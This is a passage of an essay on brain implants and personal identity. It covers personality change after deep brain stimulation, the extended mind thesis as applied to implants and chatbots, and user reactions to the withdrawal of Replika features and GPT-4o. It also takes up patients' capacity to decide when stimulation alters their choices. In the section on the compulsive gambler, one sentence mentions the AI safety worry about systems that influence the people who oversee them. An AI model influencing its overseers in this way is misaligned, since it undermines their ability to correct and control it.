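Pugh and colleagues also think that the cause of a change matters less than the debate suggests, since a patient with no other effective treatment faces much the same choice either way. That argument is persuasive for the decision to have the operation, but less so once the device is running. They note that some newer electrodes let a clinician steer the current. If a change comes from current spilling into a neighbouring region, the clinician may therefore be able to remove it and keep the benefit. If the change comes from being well, no adjustment will remove it without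 making the patient ill again.

### Measuring people before and after surgery

Many of the early studies asked patients to remember what they had been like before surgery. Merner, Frazier and colleagues avoided this in *A Patient-Centered Perspective on Changes in Personal Characteristics After Deep Brain Stimulation* (2024) by starting before the operation. They asked people with Parkinson's at the Cleveland Clinic to name the three personal characteristics they most feared losing. The most common answers concerned positive emotion, which included humour, optimism and friendliness. Each patient and a care partner rated how strongly the patient showed each characteristic before surgery, and again six and twelve months after it. Of the 54 eligible patients, 52 took part, so the results don't come only from people with a complaint. All three rounds of ratings were completed by 49 pairs.

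On average, patients and care partners gave higher ratings after surgery. The researchers counted an individual change as meaningful if it was at least one standard deviation, a measure of how widely scores spread. By that test, 23 patients rated themselves higher on at least one characteristic at six months and four rated themselves lower, while care partners rated 21 patients higher and four lower. How much a patient's movement had improved did not predict the change in ratings.

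Four out of 49 is about 8%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 2% to 20%, but this is not a reliable estimate of the rate of bad personality change after DBS. Patients rated only the good qualities they had thought of in advance, so the scales could easily miss new recklessness or a sudden devotion to one singer. A fourth, general rating of how much the patient still thought, felt and acted as before the illness partly makes up for this. The researchers also gave standard personality questionnaires, but the paper does not report those results. All the patients came from one hospital, more than nine in ten were white, and there was no comparison group.

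An earlier study, *Personality Changes after Deep Brain Stimulation in Parkinson's Disease*, had less reassuring results. Its 40 patients completed standard questionnaires before surgery and after three months of stimulation. They scored lower on persistence the second time, and their relatives reported that they planned ahead less. The two studies don't necessarily conflict. Clinicians see temporary changes at around three months, and a patient can plan ahead less while remaining just as funny and kind.

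Two studies from 2025 are hard to interpret because they have no measurements from before treatment. Arten and Hamdan (2025), in *Effects of deep brain stimulation on personality and executive function*, compared 23 people with Parkinson's who had deep brain stimulation (DBS), 23 who took only medication and 23 healthy people. They conclude that DBS had no significant impact on personality traits, yet the DBS group scored clearly lower on extraversion (23.0, compared with 27.6 for the medication group and 29.8 for the healthy group). That difference may have nothing to do with the electrodes, because the DBS patients had been ill for 17 years on average, about twice as long as the medication group, and were more depressed.

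In *Personality Trait Changes After Device-Aided Therapy*, researchers questioned 17 patients with DBS, 15 who received their drugs through a pump, and relatives of both. They found reports of personality change in both groups. Patients with a pump have no electrode in the brain, so electrodes can't be the only explanation. However, the answers relied on people's memories of life before treatment.

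### What else could be responsible

Parkinson's itself is an obvious possible cause of personality changes after implant surgery. *Pragmatism and the Importance of Interdisciplinary Teams in Investigating Personality Changes* explains that the disease damages circuits involved in emotion, motivation and judgement. It can bring depression, apathy or delusions without any surgery. In *The structure of personality in Parkinson’s disease*, Vicentin, Chiriatti and Cona (2026) note that earlier studies linked the disease to lower extraversion and openness and to higher neuroticism, though inconsistently. Because the disease keeps progressing after surgery, a wife who compares her husband at 60 with how he was before surgery at 55 is seeing the effects of five more years of Parkinson's as well as those of the stimulator.

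Random assignment can deal with this problem, because the disease progresses in both groups. Witt and colleagues assessed 60 patients randomly assigned to DBS and 63 assigned to the best available medication. Over six months, ten people in the DBS group and eight in the medication group had severe psychiatric adverse events. Without the comparison, researchers might have blamed the electrodes for all ten cases. Anxiety fell more with DBS, while verbal fluency and some other mental skills declined. The trial did not measure personality traits, however, and it excluded people with a history of major psychiatric illness, who may be at greater risk.

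Even a randomised trial of this kind can't separate the effects of the current from those of the change in medication that follows surgery. The DBS patients cut their daily dose of Parkinson's drugs by about half, while the comparison group's dose barely changed. Those drugs can cause impulsive behaviour such as compulsive gambling, so if a patient stops gambling after the operation, the smaller dose may be the reason.

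Recovery itself can change a person's relationships. Someone who has depended on a spouse for years may suddenly be able to go out alone, and the spouse may find this selfish. Merner and colleagues quote an early French study that attributed its patients' social difficulties to the strain of rejoining family and working life rather than to altered personalities. Psychologists who study epilepsy surgery call this strain the burden of normality.

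Expectations can also affect what patients and relatives report. They know about the electrodes, and many have heard that brain implants can change people, so they may notice a burst of temper that they would once have ignored. Hope can have the opposite effect and raise the ratings. The agreement between patients and care partners in Cleveland is reassuring, but people who live together can have the same hopes. Expectation may also be why some patients in the Barcelona depression trial grew anxious before they lost stimulation.

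### The same change, welcome or dreaded

In *He's Back so I'm Not Alone*, Thomson, Segrave and colleagues (2020) interviewed 11 people with Parkinson's and their caregivers before surgery and nine months after. As the title suggests, some caregivers felt that deep brain stimulation had given them back the person they knew before the illness. *Caregivers' burden and deep brain stimulation for Parkinson disease*, a review that covers the study, reports that the personality changes were most pronounced where people linked them to the progress of the disease.

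Other families described changes they found harder to classify. In *Parkinson's Disease and Deep Brain Stimulation Have an Impact on My Life*, a caregiver says that a man who had never cried at films now wept as soon as one became emotional. Others in the same study reported irritability, euphoria, impatience or selfishness. Some of these changes faded within months, others lasted, and a few were stronger versions of traits that had appeared earlier in the illness. A questionnaire might record that the man had become more emotional, but it could not show whether his family welcomed the change.

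The reason for the surgery also affects how people judge the result. If a man becomes bolder after an operation for tremor, the change may seem like a side effect. *Phenomenological Changes Associated with Deep Brain Stimulation for Obsessive Compulsive Disorder* argues that the same boldness may be part of the recovery in someone who has spent decades checking locks. *Personal and relational changes following deep brain stimulation for treatment-resistant depression* cites two researchers who go further, holding that psychiatric DBS has failed if it leaves the personality unchanged. That study's own participants, six patients and five caregivers, hoped treatment would restore the person who existed before the depression.

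That hope depends on having an earlier self to go back to. Most of those patients had become depressed as adults and could remember who they had been before. Mr B. had been ill since he was about 13, so neither he nor his doctors could know what sort of man he would have been without the disorder, or what music he would have liked.

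## Can an AI be part of someone's mind?

Patient 6 in the Australian epilepsy trial said that her seizure-warning device had become her. If the extended mind thesis is right, this could be literally true, although most people would take it as a figure of speech. Switching off the device would then be more like damaging her memory than taking away a useful possession.

### Otto's notebook

In *The extended mind*, Clark and Chalmers (1998) argued for the thesis with two imaginary museum visitors. Inga hears about an exhibition at the Museum of Modern Art, remembers that the museum is on 53rd Street, and walks there. Otto has Alzheimer's disease, so he carries a notebook everywhere and writes down whatever he learns. He hears about the same exhibition, looks up the address in his notebook, and walks to 53rd Street.

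Inga believed that the museum was on 53rd Street even before she thought about it, because the information was in her memory. Clark and Chalmers argue that Otto believed it before he opened the notebook, because the entry plays the same role for him. They also imagine a twin of Otto who is physically identical from the skin inwards but once wrote down 51st Street by mistake. The twin walks to 51st Street. Since nothing inside the two men differs, Clark and Chalmers conclude that the difference in belief lies in the notebooks.

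The example rests on what philosophers call the parity principle. If something in the outside world does a job that we would call thinking if it happened in the head, then it is part of the thinking. Clark and Chalmers allowed, however, that conscious experiences might depend on the brain alone, which matters for implants that change how people feel.

They listed four features that make Otto's case a clear one:

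- He rarely acts without consulting the notebook when it holds relevant information.
- He can get at the information easily.
- He believes what he reads there automatically.
- He consciously accepted the information at some point in the past, and wrote it down for that reason.

They were unsure about the fourth feature, because a person might pick up a belief without ever consciously accepting it. The fewer of these features a case has, the less clearly the object belongs to the person's mind, and some cases may have no definite answer.

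### Connected to a mind, or part of one?

Critics answer that something can be connected to a mind, and even essential to it, without being part of it. A person whose kidneys fail will soon be unable to think clearly, but kidneys are not part of the mind. Philosophers use the term "coupling-constitution fallacy" for the mistake of treating something that causes or supports thinking as part of the thinking itself.

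The rival view, embedded cognition, is that thinking stays in the brain, even when a person could not manage without the tools that support it. This view explains Otto's walk just as well. On this view, he starts out believing only that the address is in his notebook, and he comes to believe that the museum is on 53rd Street when he reads the page.

Clark and Chalmers anticipated this reading and thought it added a pointless step. Nobody explains Inga's walk by citing her beliefs about her own memory, and Otto uses his notebook as habitually as she uses her memory. They also answered some simpler objections. A thief could take the notebook, but a surgeon could also damage Inga's memory. Otto can't read in the shower, but Inga can't recall addresses while asleep.

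Other differences between memory and a notebook are harder to dismiss. Learning a new phone number can make the old one harder to recall, whereas a notebook keeps both equally well. Ink marks also have meaning only because people have agreed how to read them. Defenders of the thesis reply that a person with an unusual memory would still have beliefs, and that people can picture written words in their heads.

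The kidney example counts against the view that dependence is enough, but Clark and Chalmers asked for more than dependence. Otto's notebook, unlike a kidney, holds information that guides what he does. Philosophers still disagree about whether something that does the job of a belief is therefore a belief. An experiment is unlikely to settle this, because both sides expect Otto to walk to 53rd Street. Clark and Chalmers themselves seem not to have been equally convinced, since a footnote explains that their names appear in order of how strongly they believed the thesis.

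### Why the skull doesn't decide it

Another of Clark and Chalmers's examples, closer to a brain implant, comes from the computer game Tetris, in which players fit falling shapes into gaps. Players take about a second to rotate a shape in their heads but about three-tenths of a second to choose and press the rotate button, which they use partly to find out whether a shape will fit. Clark and Chalmers ask the reader to imagine an implant that rotates the shapes as fast as the button does. If rotating a shape with the implant counts as thinking, it is hard to see why rotating it with the button doesn't, since the obvious difference is that the implant is inside the skull and the button is outside it.

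A critic who counts neither of them as part of the mind needs a better reason than location, because the implant is already inside the skull. Some objects inside the skull are plainly not part of anyone's mind, such as a metal clip that a surgeon has left on a weak blood vessel.

The four conditions give a more useful test. The table applies them to a stimulator for tremor, a seizure predictor, a speech decoder like Casey Harrell's, and a chatbot that someone consults all day.

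| System | Is it always there? | Is the information easy to get? | Does the user trust it automatically? | Did the user accept the information earlier? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tremor stimulator | Yes, while it has power | It gives the user none | Does not apply | Does not apply |
| Seizure predictor | Yes | Yes, the alert comes by itself | Some users do | No, each warning is new |
| Speech decoder | For hours a day, after setup | Yes, once it is running | No, the user checks the sentences | No, approval comes afterwards |
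| Chatbot | Usually, until the company changes it | Yes | Some users do | Only for notes and facts the user supplied |

The tremor stimulator is the weakest of the four candidates for being part of someone's mind, even though its electrodes are deep in the brain. It stores none of the patient's beliefs and no information the patient could look up. If healthy brain tissue steadied the hand in the same way, most people would call that control of movement rather than thought. An adaptive stimulator reads brain signals, but it still gives the patient no information.

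The seizure predictor might be part of one person's mind and not another's, depending on how they use it. Patient 4 ignored the warnings, while Patient 6 planned her baths and her baking around them. Unlike Otto's addresses, the warnings contain information the user never knew before, so the device works more like an extra sense than a memory. It therefore fails the fourth condition, though Clark and Chalmers themselves doubted that condition.

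Harrell checks and corrects what the decoder produces rather than trusting it automatically. The decoder also seems more like a voice than a memory, since losing it would leave Harrell with the same beliefs and wishes but a much slower way to express them. But Clark and Chalmers mention a philosopher who thinks best by writing, and a person who works out an idea by watching their sentences appear on a screen may likewise be doing some of the thinking through the decoder.

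*Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) argues that a person who uses a language model well does not accept its answers automatically, so the model fails Clark and Chalmers's third condition and "is consulted, not extended". This has the awkward implication that somebody who believes everything a chatbot writes comes closer to having an extended mind than somebody who checks. In 1998, Clark and Chalmers expected the internet to fail their test unless the user was unusually reliant on computers, skilled with them and trusting, which probably describes far more people now.

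A chatbot could meet all four conditions for being part of its user's mind, and the user could still be better off without it. *Hallucinating with AI* (2025) uses Otto's case to discuss delusions that people form together with chatbots. According to *Doom Researching* (2026), Clark has since applied the thesis to generative AI and called for "extended cognitive hygiene", meaning that people should be careful about which parts of their thinking they hand over.

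### Could a right protect the device itself?

Some human rights texts protect mental integrity, a person's interest in freedom from unwanted interference with the mind. Writers on the subject usually treat brain implants as a threat to it. Tesink, Douglas and colleagues (2024), in *Right to mental integrity and neurotechnologies*, ask what would change if the extended mind thesis were true, without arguing that it is. Their reasoning has four steps:

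1. The right protects people at least against someone who, without consent, intentionally alters their mental states by physically altering whatever those states consist of.
2. If the thesis is true, mental states can consist partly of things outside the brain. Tearing the museum's address out of Otto's notebook could then infringe his right, just as tampering with Inga's brain would infringe hers.
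3. Some implants interact with the brain so closely and continuously that they would probably pass even a strict test for being part of the mind.
4. The right would therefore protect such an implant, and altering it, switching it off or removing it without consent could infringe the right.

The first step is cautious, but it leaves out many of the ways devices stop working. A battery can run flat without anyone intending it. A company that ends a product to save money may know that some users will suffer, but it isn't trying to alter their minds. Tesink and colleagues say the right covers "at least" intentional alteration, which leaves room for a broader version, but someone would have to argue for it.

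The second step has consequences well beyond implants. Tesink and colleagues accept that prison could infringe the right in the same way as a brain intervention, because it separates people from phones and other objects that form part of their minds. Some readers will see that as a reason to take prison more seriously, while others will doubt the thesis or conclude that a right so easily infringed cannot be very strong.

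Step three is the weakest. One of the paper's examples is a woman with severe depression whose implant read her brain activity and stimulated her brain whenever the activity crossed a threshold. Tesink and colleagues argue that this feedback loop would satisfy a demanding condition from the philosopher Orestis Palermos, who requires continuous influence in both directions. His condition is sensibly meant to stop every camera or guidebook from counting as part of somebody's mind. But the loop shows only that the implant and the brain affect each other, which the critics say is not enough. An insulin pump that responds to blood sugar is also in a loop with its user, and it affects the user's mood and concentration. The depression implant also gave the woman no information to act on. It changed how she felt, and Clark and Chalmers left open whether feelings can extend beyond the brain.

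The paper's other example is Patient R, who lost her seizure-warning implant. Tesink and colleagues first say the device detected epileptic activity and alerted her, but later write that its "electrical currents" had altered the physical basis of her mental states, which a device that only warns does not do. The error matters because the implant gave her information to act on, so her case is closer to Otto's than the case of the woman with depression is.

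Even if these arguments succeed, the right belongs to the patient and not to the machine, so a patient who wants the implant switched off can have it switched off. Other people may sometimes have good enough reasons to override the right, for instance if an unconscious patient has an infection around the hardware. A right against interference is also different from a right to a service. Someone who tears a page out of Otto's notebook has interfered with him, but a shop that stops selling notebooks has not. When the AI runs on a company's own computers, it is hard to say whether the company is interfering with the person or ending a service when it withdraws the AI.

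### Replika in 2023

Several companies have changed or withdrawn non-implanted AI that people relied on. Replika is an app that gives each user an AI companion, which may act as a friend, partner or spouse. On 3 February 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered the company to stop processing Italians' data, citing reports that children could see sexual content. The company responded by removing erotic roleplay for users everywhere. Companions that had been affectionate the day before now answered erotic messages with "let's change the subject". On 24 March, the company let people who had joined before February go back to the old version.

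De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues (2024), in *Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI*, collected 12,793 posts from Replika forums on Reddit in January and February of that year. They searched for phrases such as "I feel alone" to find posts that mentioned mental health problems. These rose from 4 (0.13%) before the change to 63 (0.65%) after it, a fivefold increase in share from a tiny base. But when the researchers read 100 posts that appeared to concern serious problems, they found that only 34 explicitly mentioned any, though 32 of those blamed the change. Mentions of refunds rose much more, from 3 to 321. Many users were almost certainly upset, but the figures can't show how many became ill, because distressed users may have been the most likely to post.

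The researchers also surveyed Replika users. One group of 101 rated themselves closer to their companion than to a close friend, but less close than to a close relative. Another 120 imagined permanently losing various things and rated how much they would mourn each on a 100-point scale. Their Replika scored 64, more than a car or a favourite app but less than a pet, at 75. The participants were volunteers from Replika's online communities, so they were probably more devoted than the average user.

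### GPT-4o in 2025 and 2026

GPT-4o was the default model in OpenAI's chatbot ChatGPT for 451 days, according to *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026). OpenAI replaced it with GPT-5 on 7 August 2025. Willison (2025), a software developer, pointed out that the older models disappeared from a person's account as soon as GPT-5 arrived, with no transition period.

Users protested under the hashtag #keep4o, and within days OpenAI restored GPT-4o for paying customers. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, admitted that suddenly removing models people depended on in their work "was a mistake", according to Thurrott's *OpenAI Brings Back its GPT-4o Model to ChatGPT Following GPT-5 Criticism*. VentureBeat's *OpenAI brings GPT-4o back as a default for all paying ChatGPT users* reported that Altman also promised "plenty of notice" if OpenAI ever removed the model again.

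Even after GPT-4o was restored, it did not always answer the users who selected it. In September 2025, the head of ChatGPT confirmed that the system could switch to a different model partway through a sensitive or emotional conversation, whichever model the user had chosen. Someone who used GPT-4o as Otto used his notebook could therefore get some answers from a model they had not chosen.

On 29 January 2026, OpenAI (2026) gave 15 days' notice that it would remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT, saying that newer models had improved and only 0.1% of users still chose it each day. The company didn't say how many people that was, but it would be 100,000 out of every 100 million users. If the figure includes free users, it understates the model's popularity among those who could choose it, since OpenAI had restored it only for paying customers.

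OpenAI's announcement also said that nothing was changing "at this time" in the API, the service that lets developers build on its models. That was true then, but on 17 February, according to Wu, the company removed the API version that was updated to match the one in ChatGPT, leaving developers with older versions. Some business customers kept GPT-4o inside their customised chatbots until 3 April, according to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*. Everyone else's old conversations continued with newer models.

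The records of past conversations, the part of a chatbot most like Otto's notebook, survived. Users lost the chatbot's particular way of responding to them. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions* that some tried to rebuild it before the deadline.

The campaign to save GPT-4o was still going in October 2026, when one supporter proposed that OpenAI release the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. He said supporters wanted to keep the finished dish and were not asking for the recipe, the Chinese news site 凤凰网 reported in *下架8个月，GPT-4o的拯救行动居然还在继续* (2026). With the weights, users could run the model themselves, and OpenAI could no longer take it away from them. A month later, OpenAI set a retirement date for GPT-5.6, and fans of that model made similar complaints (Blake, 2026, *OpenAI sets retirement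 date for GPT-5.6*).

### Losing a friend and losing a way of thinking

Most of this grief is evidence against the idea that chatbots become parts of people's minds. People who say they have lost a friend are describing someone else, which is not how people talk about losing their memory for street names. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) quotes a user whose companion, Rui, existed only in GPT-4o: "Without the 4o, he's not Rui."

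Lai's study is the best attempt to separate the two kinds of loss. Two researchers read 1,482 English-language posts from 381 accounts, dated 6 to 14 August 2025. They found emotional attachment in 402 posts and practical dependence, such as reliance on GPT-4o at work, in 192. These counts include 93 posts that showed both. Of the 501 posts that showed either, about 62% showed only attachment, about 20% showed only practical dependence, and about 19% showed both.

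Wu's larger collection has a similar balance. Among 22,879 posts that gave a reason for keeping GPT-4o, 36.7% mentioned trust or the relationship, and 11.4% mentioned personalised help or a history of working together. In more than a quarter, users complained that nothing else was an adequate replacement. Wu, an independent researcher, had a language model sort the posts, so these percentages deserve less confidence than Lai's. Both collections also include only posts from people who cared enough to use a protest hashtag.

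Practical dependence is closer to what Clark and Chalmers had in mind, but it doesn't prove that an AI is part of someone's mind. One person in Lai's study called GPT-4o a partner in their creative business and described its sudden loss as a huge blow. That could mean that some of the person's thinking took place in conversation with the model, or equally that they had lost a good colleague. *The Epistemic Politics of AI Anthropomorphism* (2026) argues that when an AI system forms part of how somebody thinks, they experience limits on it as limits on their own thinking, and that users often have evidence about this which companies lack. Users do have such evidence, but they can only report how the loss felt. To learn whether they also thought less well, researchers would have to test the same people on the same tasks before and after a model was withdrawn, and neither Lai nor Wu did that.

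The two kinds of loss can also occur together. Clark and Chalmers thought that in a very interdependent couple, one partner's memory might play the same role for the other as the notebook does for Otto. When her husband dies, a widow can also lose her knowledge of where everything is, because he was the one who remembered it. In Wu's data, 63% of the posts that mentioned personalised help or shared work also mentioned trust or the relationship.

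### If the thesis is false

Even if the critics are right that all of these systems are only tools, taking one away could still wrong its user. Most people don't regard a wheelchair as part of its user's body, but they would think it seriously wrong to take one away without warning. Tesink and colleagues argue similarly that even if Patient R's mind was entirely in her brain, removing the implant might have infringed her right to mental integrity because of the anguish it caused.

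The thesis mainly changes what a user has to prove. If the device is part of the mind, removing it without consent is an interference even if the person feels no worse. If it isn't, the user has to show harm. Parkinson's patients in withdrawal could easily do that, but the boilermaker in Paris could not, because he stayed well after his stimulator's battery ran out.

Ranking the four systems by the harm of stopping them also gives a different order. A stimulator that controls Parkinson's tremor is a poor candidate for being part of a mind, yet stopping it can kill the patient. A chatbot may come much closer to Otto's notebook, but most people who lose one can open another the same day. Some will find no comfort in that. They can reasonably ask for proper notice, time to move their work, and a way to return to the old version if the replacement doesn't work for them, though not for a chatbot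 that runs forever. The option to return seems to help. De Freitas and colleagues asked users of companion apps to imagine that an update had made their companion cold. Expected mourning averaged 51 out of 100, but 39 if the company also let users return to the old version.

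## Whose decision counts if the device changes what the person wants?

Patients can normally refuse a treatment or ask their doctors to stop it, so the obvious person to control a brain implant is the one who has it. This works well as long as that person gives the same answer whether the implant is on or off, but some people don't. An on/off discrepancy is a difference in a person's choice, or capacity to choose, that depends on whether the device is running. Doctors who want to follow such a patient's wishes have to decide whether to ask with the device on or off.

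### The man who chose the psychiatric ward

The best-known case comes from the Netherlands. *Manipulation of mental competence* (Leentjens, Visser-Vandewalle and colleagues, 2004) describes a 62-year-old man with advanced Parkinson's disease. Three years earlier, surgeons had placed electrodes in his subthalamic nucleus, a structure deep in the brain that helps control movement. Stimulation let him move but also made him manic. He had grandiose ideas, behaved chaotically and ran up serious debts. A mood-stabilising drug did not help, and his doctors considered him mentally incompetent.

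When they adjusted the stimulator, the mania lifted and his insight and judgement returned, but so did his Parkinson's symptoms, which were so severe that he couldn't leave his bed. No setting in between gave him enough movement without the mania. *Ethische overwegingen bij de behandeling van psychiatrische aandoeningen met diepe hersenstimulatie* (Leentjens, Horstkötter and de Wert, 2017), co-written by the psychiatrist who reported the case, explains that the gap between too little stimulation and too much had narrowed as the disease progressed.

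The man could live in a nursing home without stimulation, clear-headed but severely disabled, or on a long-stay psychiatric ward with it, manic but able to move and look after himself reasonably well. After a thorough ethical review, his doctors asked him to choose while the stimulation was off, because that was when he was competent to decide. He chose stimulation and the ward, and was legally committed to a regional psychiatric hospital in line with his own wishes.

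The doctors seem to have chosen the best option available. If they had asked him while he was manic, he would have lacked the judgement to decide. If they had decided for him, they would have ignored his ability to decide for himself when he wasn't manic. A fixed policy of switching off any implant that makes its user manic would have left him in bed against his will.

### What a person must be able to do

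The doctors gave his answer weight because he had decision-making capacity when he gave it. Dutch law governed his case, but the law of England and Wales has a clear test that works well as a yardstick. Under section 3 of the Mental Capacity Act 2005, a person is unable to make a decision if they cannot do any one of these four things:

- understand the information relevant to the decision
- retain that information, though a short time can be enough
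- use or weigh the information in making the decision
- communicate the decision, by talking, sign language or any other means

The information relevant to a decision includes the reasonably foreseeable consequences of choosing either way or of not choosing. As Meier and D'Sa explain in *On/Off-Discrepancies in medical decision-making* (2025), the law presumes that adults have capacity, and a person lacks it only if an impairment of the mind or brain makes them unable to decide. The test for capacity applies to one decision at a time, so someone might be able to agree to a blood test but not to brain surgery.

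A manic man with growing debts might lack only the third ability. He could repeat exactly how much he owes and what will happen if he doesn't pay, but be unable to use any of that information to decide what to do.

The fourth ability matters for brain-computer interfaces. Someone who could communicate only through a speech decoder would pass the test while the decoder was running and fail when it stopped, even though their mind had not changed.

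Sometimes doctors have no good time to ask a patient what they want. *Ethische aandachtspunten bij de verdere ontwikkeling van psychiatrische diepe hersenstimulatie* (Leentjens, Schruers and colleagues, 2021) points out that people with severe addictions may swing between intoxication and withdrawal. Their periods of full capacity may be too short for a careful decision about surgery, or may not occur at all.

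### Why his answer settles less than it seems

The Dutch patient had the capacity to decide when he chose stimulation, but he was also bedridden. In *Stimulating brains, altering minds*, Glannon considers whether the patient's distress about his body could have made him incapable of choosing. Glannon answers that the man had no obvious mood disorder at the time, and that even a depressed or desperate person can understand a choice well enough to make it.

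That is probably right, but a person with capacity can still be biased when choosing between two conditions. The man could feel the effects of Parkinson's as he answered, but he could at most remember the mania. If he had been able to weigh the same options while manic, he might have had the opposite bias, since he would have felt splendid and only remembered being stuck in bed.

He also could not reverse his choice later, because he would lack capacity as soon as the stimulation resumed. Glannon argues that the doctors therefore had a duty to offer to stop the stimulation later and ask him again, unless he had refused such a review while competent. This is a sensible safeguard, although he would be immobile again at each review and have the same reason to choose stimulation. He would at least know by then what life on the ward was like, which he could only guess at the first time.

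Glannon also asks how the man could benefit if mania turned him into someone else. He answers that the man would probably still remember being unable to move, and that the relief would be a benefit in any case. He borrows the philosopher Ronald Dworkin's distinction between experiential interests, which concern how life feels, and critical interests, which concern a person's values and commitments. He thinks the man's interest in feeling better outweighed his other values.

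That may underestimate the man's reasons. Being able to wash and dress without help can be a matter of dignity as well as comfort, so he may have been acting on his values. Other people would choose differently. Glannon mentions Sigmund Freud, who had painful mouth cancer for years but took nothing stronger than aspirin until the very end because he wanted to think clearly. Someone with Freud's priorities might well have chosen the nursing home, and the doctors would have had just as much reason to respect that choice.

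The Dutch case was easy in one respect, because the man had capacity in only one state and his doctors never had to choose between two answers he was competent to give.

### Two patients who wanted to be happier

A 33-year-old German man with obsessive-compulsive disorder and severe anxiety wanted a higher setting on a stimulator that was already helping him. Nautilus' *Can You Overdose on Happiness?*, an extract from a book by the science writer Lone Frank, describes his visit to a hospital in Tübingen for a new battery. Like Mr B., he had electrodes in the nucleus accumbens. The neurologist Matthis Synofzik tried settings from one to five volts and asked him to rate his happiness and anxiety out of ten.

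At one volt, his happiness was about 2 and his anxiety 8. At two volts, they were 3 and 6. At four volts, his happiness reached 10 and his anxiety disappeared, and he compared the feeling to being high on drugs. Five volts felt "fantastic but a bit too much", and his anxiety jumped to 7. The two men settled on three volts, which left his happiness and anxiety roughly normal.

The next day, before going home, he asked for a higher voltage because he wanted to be a "little happier" over the coming weeks. Synofzik refused, saying that permanent rapture might be unhealthy and that people need room for normal changes of mood. The man accepted this at first but later stopped coming to his check-ups.

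Synofzik and his colleagues argued that doctors don't have to exceed an established therapeutic level just because a patient asks, and that patients don't choose their pacemaker settings either. Frank objects that few people know how to regulate a heartbeat, while everybody is an expert on their own mood. The man's request was also more considered than it might sound, because he made it after a night at the moderate setting, not during a four-volt high. But he had tried four volts only briefly, and at five volts much of his anxiety had returned. He and his doctor would have learned more from a supervised trial of a slightly higher setting than they did from arguing.

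A young Dutch woman with obsessive-compulsive disorder made a similar request, although her treatment had not reduced her compulsions. At one setting she suddenly felt very happy, and she asked the psychiatrist Damiaan Denys to leave the device there. He told her that his job was to rid her of her complaints, not to make her happy, and he turned the device off. Schermer (2011), in *Health, Happiness and Human Enhancement*, takes the case from a newspaper interview with Denys, who also co-wrote the report on Mr B. and Johnny Cash.

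Schermer doesn't think Denys's reason is enough, because doctors already do many things besides curing disease, such as cosmetic surgery. She asks instead whether the setting made the woman's life better. People can feel happy without living well, and the woman's compulsions might still have kept her from working or having close relationships. Schermer follows the philosopher L. W. Sumner, who defines well-being as being satisfied with one's life while knowing the facts about it and judging it by one's own values. She thinks the woman would probably not meet that standard once she reflected that a current was causing her happiness and that her compulsions were as bad as ever. But Schermer allows that the woman might have preferred artificial happiness to being both disabled and miserable, and that it would then be paternalistic to say she ought to go on suffering.

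Even so, Schermer concludes that turning off the device was probably justified. Respect for a patient's autonomy protects the patient from unwanted treatment, she argues, but does not oblige a doctor to provide whatever the patient wants. This argument works better for the German man, who wanted more stimulation, than for the Dutch woman, who asked to keep the stimulation she already had. Schermer also notes that the stimulation may have been relieving depression that accompanied the woman's disorder. If so, it was treating an illness, though not the one her doctors had set out to treat.

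### The man who gambled away the savings

Some people who are content with a setting would not defend it later. *The ethics of brain-computer interfaces* (2019), a feature in *Nature*, recounts Frederic Gilbert's description of a man with deep brain stimulation who began to gamble compulsively, lost his family's savings and didn't seem to care. He could understand how serious the problem was only when the stimulation was off.

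Unlike the Dutch patient, he may have seemed capable to anyone who talked to him briefly. He also had no reason to ask for a change, because the device causing the damage had removed his concern about it. Someone else, such as his wife or doctor, would have to suggest turning it off. AI safety researchers have a related worry about systems that influence the people who oversee them.

Such cases give families a reason to watch for changes, but they are not typical of DBS. The German Parkinson's guideline *Diagnostics and treatment of impulse control disorders, psychosis and delirium* cites a study of 217 patients, 23 of whom had an impulse-control disorder such as compulsive gambling before surgery. A year after surgery, 22 of the 23 had recovered completely, while eight patients in the study had developed a new disorder. Patients took smaller drug doses after surgery, which probably explains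 much of the improvement.

Turning off the stimulator may not be the only remedy. According to the review *Neuropsychological aspects of impulse control disorders in Parkinson's disease*, new addictive behaviour after surgery is probably due to a misplaced electrode or to drug doses that are still too high. If doctors can stop the gambling by reducing a drug, the man can keep using the stimulator to help him move without losing his savings, and nobody has to decide which of his two opinions counts.

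### When a capable patient gives two answers

Meier and D'Sa distinguish two ways in which stimulation can affect a decision. A threshold effect moves the person above or below the line for capacity. Stimulation moved the Dutch patient below it, but helps keep their fictional patient Margaret above it by preventing epileptic seizures that make it hard for her to retain and weigh information. A supra-threshold effect leaves capacity intact but changes what the person chooses.

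For threshold effects, Meier and D'Sa advise doctors to try turning the device off if it is on, or on if it is off, whenever a DBS patient lacks capacity, even if the chance of success is slim. They base this on the legal duty to take all practicable steps to help people decide for themselves. This goes too far for some patients. Someone who has had a stimulator for Parkinson's for ten years might become dangerously ill without it, so a slim chance of restoring capacity may not justify the risk. Meier and D'Sa do say that switching should not cause disproportionate side effects, and doctors should treat that as a firm limit.

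Supra-threshold effects are harder to handle because the patient is entitled to decide in both states. Meier and D'Sa illustrate them with another fictional patient, Ruth, whose stimulator helps her Parkinson's but lowers her mood. She now has bowel cancer. Surgeons can give her a stoma, an opening in the abdomen for waste, which would make her more comfortable but leave the cancer in place. Or they can attempt a more difficult operation to remove the cancer, which might prolong her life.

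Ruth has decision-making capacity at both appointments. At the first, with the stimulator on, she feels pessimistic and finds the risks and recovery of the larger operation unacceptable. At the second, with the stimulator off, she feels more confident about managing the operation.

Meier and D'Sa propose five ways to resolve such a discrepancy. The table applies them to Ruth's case, and then to a version in which her two appointments come in reverse order.

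| Strategy | On first, then off | Off first, then on |
|---|---|---|
| Follow the choice made in her usual device state | Stoma | Stoma |
| Follow her latest choice | Larger operation | Stoma |
| Follow her earliest choice | Stoma | Larger operation |
| Show her the reasons she gave in the other state | Depends on her response | Depends on her response |
| Change the treatments on offer | A plan she accepts in both states, if one exists | The same |

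The argument for following Ruth's usual state is that she is more likely to remain content with a choice she makes with the stimulator on, because she spends most of her time with it on and will probably recover from surgery that way too. But her doctors may later reduce the stimulation, and she might then wish she had tried to have the cancer removed. Following her usual state also gives more weight to a side effect the longer it lasts.

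Following the latest choice is closest to normal practice. Patients often change their minds, and under English law an earlier decision does not bind a person who still has capacity. Following the latest choice also gives Ruth the most time to think. But she might make that choice after only a few hours without stimulation, and the table shows that the order of her appointments could decide whether surgeons try to remove her cancer.

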